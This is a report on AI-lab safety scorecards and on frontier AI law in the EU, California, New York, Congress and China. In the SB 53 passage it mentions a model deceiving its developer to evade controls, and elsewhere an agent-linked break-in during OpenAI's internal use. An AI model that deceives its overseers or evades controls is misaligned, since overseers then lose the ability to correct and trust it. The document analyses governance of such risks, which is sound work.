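Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three scorecards, though not always in the same order. The main disagreement is about Meta, which narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but trails it in the other two. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes possible catastrophes and monitoring more explicitly than Google DeepMind's. The other scorecards also count research and reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind does better.

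This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scorecards didn't share material. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, though its own reviewers do the grading. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. An error or omission in one scorecard could easily carry over to another.

Scores depend heavily on the standard, so a company can quote whichever valid score suits it. OpenAI gets 83% for keeping promises that companies had agreed to make, but 33% against practices from industries with decades of experience. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% for its response to a list of safety policies recommended by the British government. Google DeepMind had not published a safety framework at the time. When it later did, SaferAI gave the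 framework 20%.

### What the grades measure

All three scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that reveals little about good ones. It also lists these limitations:

- It can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.
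- It can't assess some critical practices at all, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights.
- It may undervalue things that are hard to measure, including safety culture.
- Its benchmarks understate the harm that AI is already doing.
- The reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements, and letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

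The problem with disclosure is clearest for the security of model weights. Suppose one company stores its weights on isolated machines and publishes nothing about them, because a description would help thieves. Another publishes a page about its access controls, which its staff routinely bypass. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, the first gets no points and the second gets at least one. The researchers acknowledge that complete openness about security could weaken it, but note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so others could probably reveal more without helping a thief.

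The AI Safety Index depends less on company disclosure than the other two, because it also uses news reports and outside tests of models. But its reviewers disagreed on how to treat a lack of evidence. For companies with no known whistleblowing cases, some found little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported retaliation.

The reviewers also applied one of the new indicators unevenly. Several of the companies had sought military work, but the institute reports that reviewers explicitly considered this only when grading Anthropic, which still got the best grade for current harms.

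### Who does the grading

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a statement against developing superintelligence, and it now uses a company's endorsement of that statement as one of its indicators for information sharing. A company could be completely open about its models and still decline to sign. Reviewers can choose to give this indicator no weight, but it would be better to leave it out of a measure of transparency.

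Axios points out that several of the seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are prominent for their concern about advanced AI. They can still be fair, and people who have spent years studying a danger are well placed to notice a weak plan for dealing with it. Their views probably affect the grades most on existential safety and least on questions of fact, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. One reviewer rejected interpretability research as a main strategy for existential safety because "detection is not prevention". Many interpretability researchers would dispute that, and a panel that included some of them might have given Anthropic a higher grade.

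The institute could show how much this matters by publishing the individual grades without names. It keeps them confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether seven people broadly agreed on a D+ or one F pulled down several Cs. SaferAI publishes its reasons, which makes them easier to challenge.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair criticism of some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework and answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. Alibaba Cloud, which also releases model weights, scored higher.

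### Do better grades mean fewer accidents?

Nobody has shown that companies with higher grades have fewer serious incidents. OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment, and the institute considered OpenAI the strongest company in that domain. The index came out in July 2026, the same month OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. One incident can't prove that the grade was wrong, especially since companies with the most capable agents have more opportunities for this kind of accident.

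A proper test would compare each company's grade with its later incidents. With only nine companies, the correlation between the grade and incident rankings would have to be about 0.7 or stronger to be statistically significant. Researchers would also have to adjust for how many people use each company's models and how powerful those models are. The hardest problem is that more transparent companies report more of their own incidents, so the most transparent company could have both the best grade and the longest list of incidents.

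The reviewers' comments pointed to the danger more clearly than the C+ grade, which showed only that no company had scored higher. The report noted that OpenAI completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, and urged it to assess the risks of internal deployment beforehand. The break-in also began during internal use. A director who read that recommendation in July would have known to ask OpenAI's executives whether they assessed those risks before using a model internally.

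Scorecards can also be useful by changing what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the fact that more than half of the companies had answered it. But five of nine answered in 2026, compared with five of eight in the previous edition. Kulp also reports Tegmark's more specific claim that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. A scorecard can most easily produce improvements like publishing a policy, which gives employees something to hold the company to. Publishing a policy can also raise a company's grade before anyone has used the policy to report a problem.

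## Which practices does the law require, and how have companies responded?

By December 2026, the European Union and California had rules in force governing the internal practices of frontier AI developers, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is harder to ignore than a failing grade from a nonprofit. The rules differ mainly in whether they require a company to adopt certain practices or only to disclose what it does.

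### The EU's code

The binding duties are in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

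These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, but not the duties in Article 55.

Article 55 is short, so most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the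 Act, while those that don't sign have to show this another way.

The eighth commitment turns several of the recommendations of Hendrycks and colleagues into duties. A signatory must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and the code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
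- The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

This arrangement is the three lines of defence that banks use, with a board above them. Companies can choose another that suits their structure, but they would have to justify it. Meta's would probably be hard to justify, because its Director of Alignment and Risk reports to the executive who approves releases. Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a figure of 30% of research scientists, but the code sets no such figure.

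Under the code, signatories should also promote a "healthy risk culture". In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff. Employees can challenge decisions, and their incentives don't reward excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff say they feel able to raise concerns and know how to. People use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblowing policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

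Some of these are easy to check, since an inspector could ask for the survey results or the date of the last reminder. But they are only examples, so a company that ran no survey could still argue that its culture was healthy. The duty is most useful for giving the regulator a reason to ask questions that a company could previously decline to answer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a template with separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture, which should at least make a missing answer obvious.

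The code also requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A public call open for 20 business days counts as looking. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could apply to many releases.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

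Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, outside assessors, internal governance and the protection of unreleased weights, but lets the company decide what to say about each. A company that promises to test for biological weapons every six months breaks the law if it misses a test, while a promise to test "where appropriate" would be very hard to break.

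A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore legally binds companies to their current promises, but would not have stopped any of them from dropping a promise to pause. It does require a report with each new frontier model, so releasing one without a model card, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now probably be illegal.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Its definition of a reportable incident is narrower. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the Hugging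 Face break-in, so whether a similar event had to be reported would depend on how the fourth kind was interpreted. The EU code covers such an event more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, signed in March, as closely tracking SB 53. One difference, noted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that the state's financial regulator gets broad powers to make rules, so it could add detail without a new law.

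In the table, "practice" means that the law requires a company to adopt the practice, and "disclosure" means that it requires the company to describe what it does. Both state laws also require the company to follow the practices it describes in its framework.

| | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Practice: write it, follow it and give it to the regulator; publish a summary only where needed | Practice: write, follow and publish it | Practice: write, follow and publish it |
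| Risk assessment | Practice: before release and afterwards, against limits set in advance | Disclosure: methods in the framework, results in release reports | Disclosure: much as in California |
| Assigned responsibility | Practice: oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Disclosure: internal governance | Disclosure: internal governance |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Practice: outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Disclosure: whether and how outsiders took part | Disclosure: whether and how outsiders took part |
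| Incident reporting | Practice: within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Practice: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Practice: within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Practice: no retaliation; yearly reminders | Practice: protects staff who handle the gravest risks; anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act itself |
| Security | Practice: protection against insiders and outside attackers | Disclosure: how the company protects unreleased weights | Disclosure: how the company protects unreleased weights |
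| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's rules are stronger in almost every row of the table, but the public sees less. Mistral signed the code but has not published a safety framework. It may have given one to the regulator, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

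The gap between the penalties is even wider than it looks. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that.

More state rules may follow. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws on frontier developers by June, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that Illinois had passed a bill. In November, new proposals in California called for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The federal government may try to overturn some of these laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act, following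 a White House order against state AI laws.

### What lawmakers took out

Both state laws began as tougher proposals. SB 1047, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote.

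New York also dropped requirements from its bill before finalizing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits and whistleblower protection among the provisions that appeared in earlier drafts but not in the final act. The version that passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Later amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

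The requirements that survived into law are mostly for documents that leading developers already produced. The audits and release bans that were dropped would have let others contradict the company. These were also the practices developers were least willing to include in their own frameworks.

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026, but it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

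The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, large developers would write, publish and follow a framework that met minimum federal requirements under the July text. Outside organisations licensed by the government would verify their compliance. In November, Trahan released a revised version that sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, a Republican, has so far not formally sponsored it.

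Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval requirement most closely resembles the release bans that lawmakers removed from earlier drafts of the state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most direct role inside companies. Government evaluators would work there and test models before the company used them internally or released them. The bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and set civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could also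 require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace of releases Gomez and colleagues reported, a developer would put out about five major models in that time. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

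The White House has moved faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline alone doesn't determine what those auditors will be allowed to see.

### Chinese rules

China regulates mainly what AI services produce for the public. Under interim measures from 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets numerical targets for models, such as refusing at least 95% of the test questions they are supposed to refuse.

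Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics review committee. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance. A developer could meet the binding rules without appointing a chief risk officer or letting an outside auditor examine its internal models.

### How the companies responded

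OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole EU code in the summer of 2025, though Google warned that parts of it could slow approvals or expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second objection has some basis, since Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention risk committees or staff surveys. But the Act still applied to Meta, and the Commission warned that companies that didn't sign could expect more requests for information.

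xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and objected particularly to the copyright rules. xAI thereby accepted the commitment to define who is responsible for risk. The framework it published a few weeks later still doesn't name anyone who decides on a release, which suggests that a signature can run well ahead of the practice.

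Companies became more supportive of state bills as the bills became weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk backed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction after it became law. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and asked for a federal law as well.

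Some in the industry have funded opposition to AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage such regulation, began with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the fund was struggling, with no new donations in the latest quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

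That October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The leak embarrassed the company because it has asked for regulation more consistently than its rivals. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

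### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandatory audits object first to their cost and to the secrets auditors would see. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who warned that a federal bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The worry about secrets is reasonable, but cost is a weaker objection for large developers. By Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate, a basic audit would cost the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large 0.12% of its revenue. A thorough audit would cost several times as much, which would be a noticeable expense for a company of that size but not for OpenAI.

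A better argument is that nobody yet knows what to require. Hochul complained that the first RAISE text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but a law can just as easily be too specific. A law as detailed as Anthropic's first policy would probably have become outdated as quickly as the policy did.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules assumes an industry of private assessors that would have to be built from scratch. The blueprint's pre-release check would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently itself.

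These objections carry little weight against duties that don't depend on the science of testing. A legislature can protect whistleblowers, require a named person to sign each release, or make the company tell its board about rejected safety advice without knowing how to measure a model's knowledge of virology. These duties would be among the easiest to impose, yet both state laws require companies only to describe their governance.

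The last objection is that regulation favours large firms, which can afford compliance departments. Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 53 could drive start-ups out of the market and entrench the biggest companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was harsher about the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026, which included mandatory outside testing and the proposed waiting period. Axios reported that he called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

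SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which partly addresses the concern that regulation favours the current leaders. Anthropic has likewise proposed exempting start-ups from federal requirements. But a waiting period or a licence could still help those leaders, because a newcomer that grew past the threshold would face rules that its older rivals had helped to write and had years to prepare for.

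Sacks's suspicion of companies that draft their own regulation is also fair, as the leaked bill shows. But the bill's critics thought it required too little of Anthropic, which is a reason for lawmakers to write stricter rules without the company's help rather than to have no rules.
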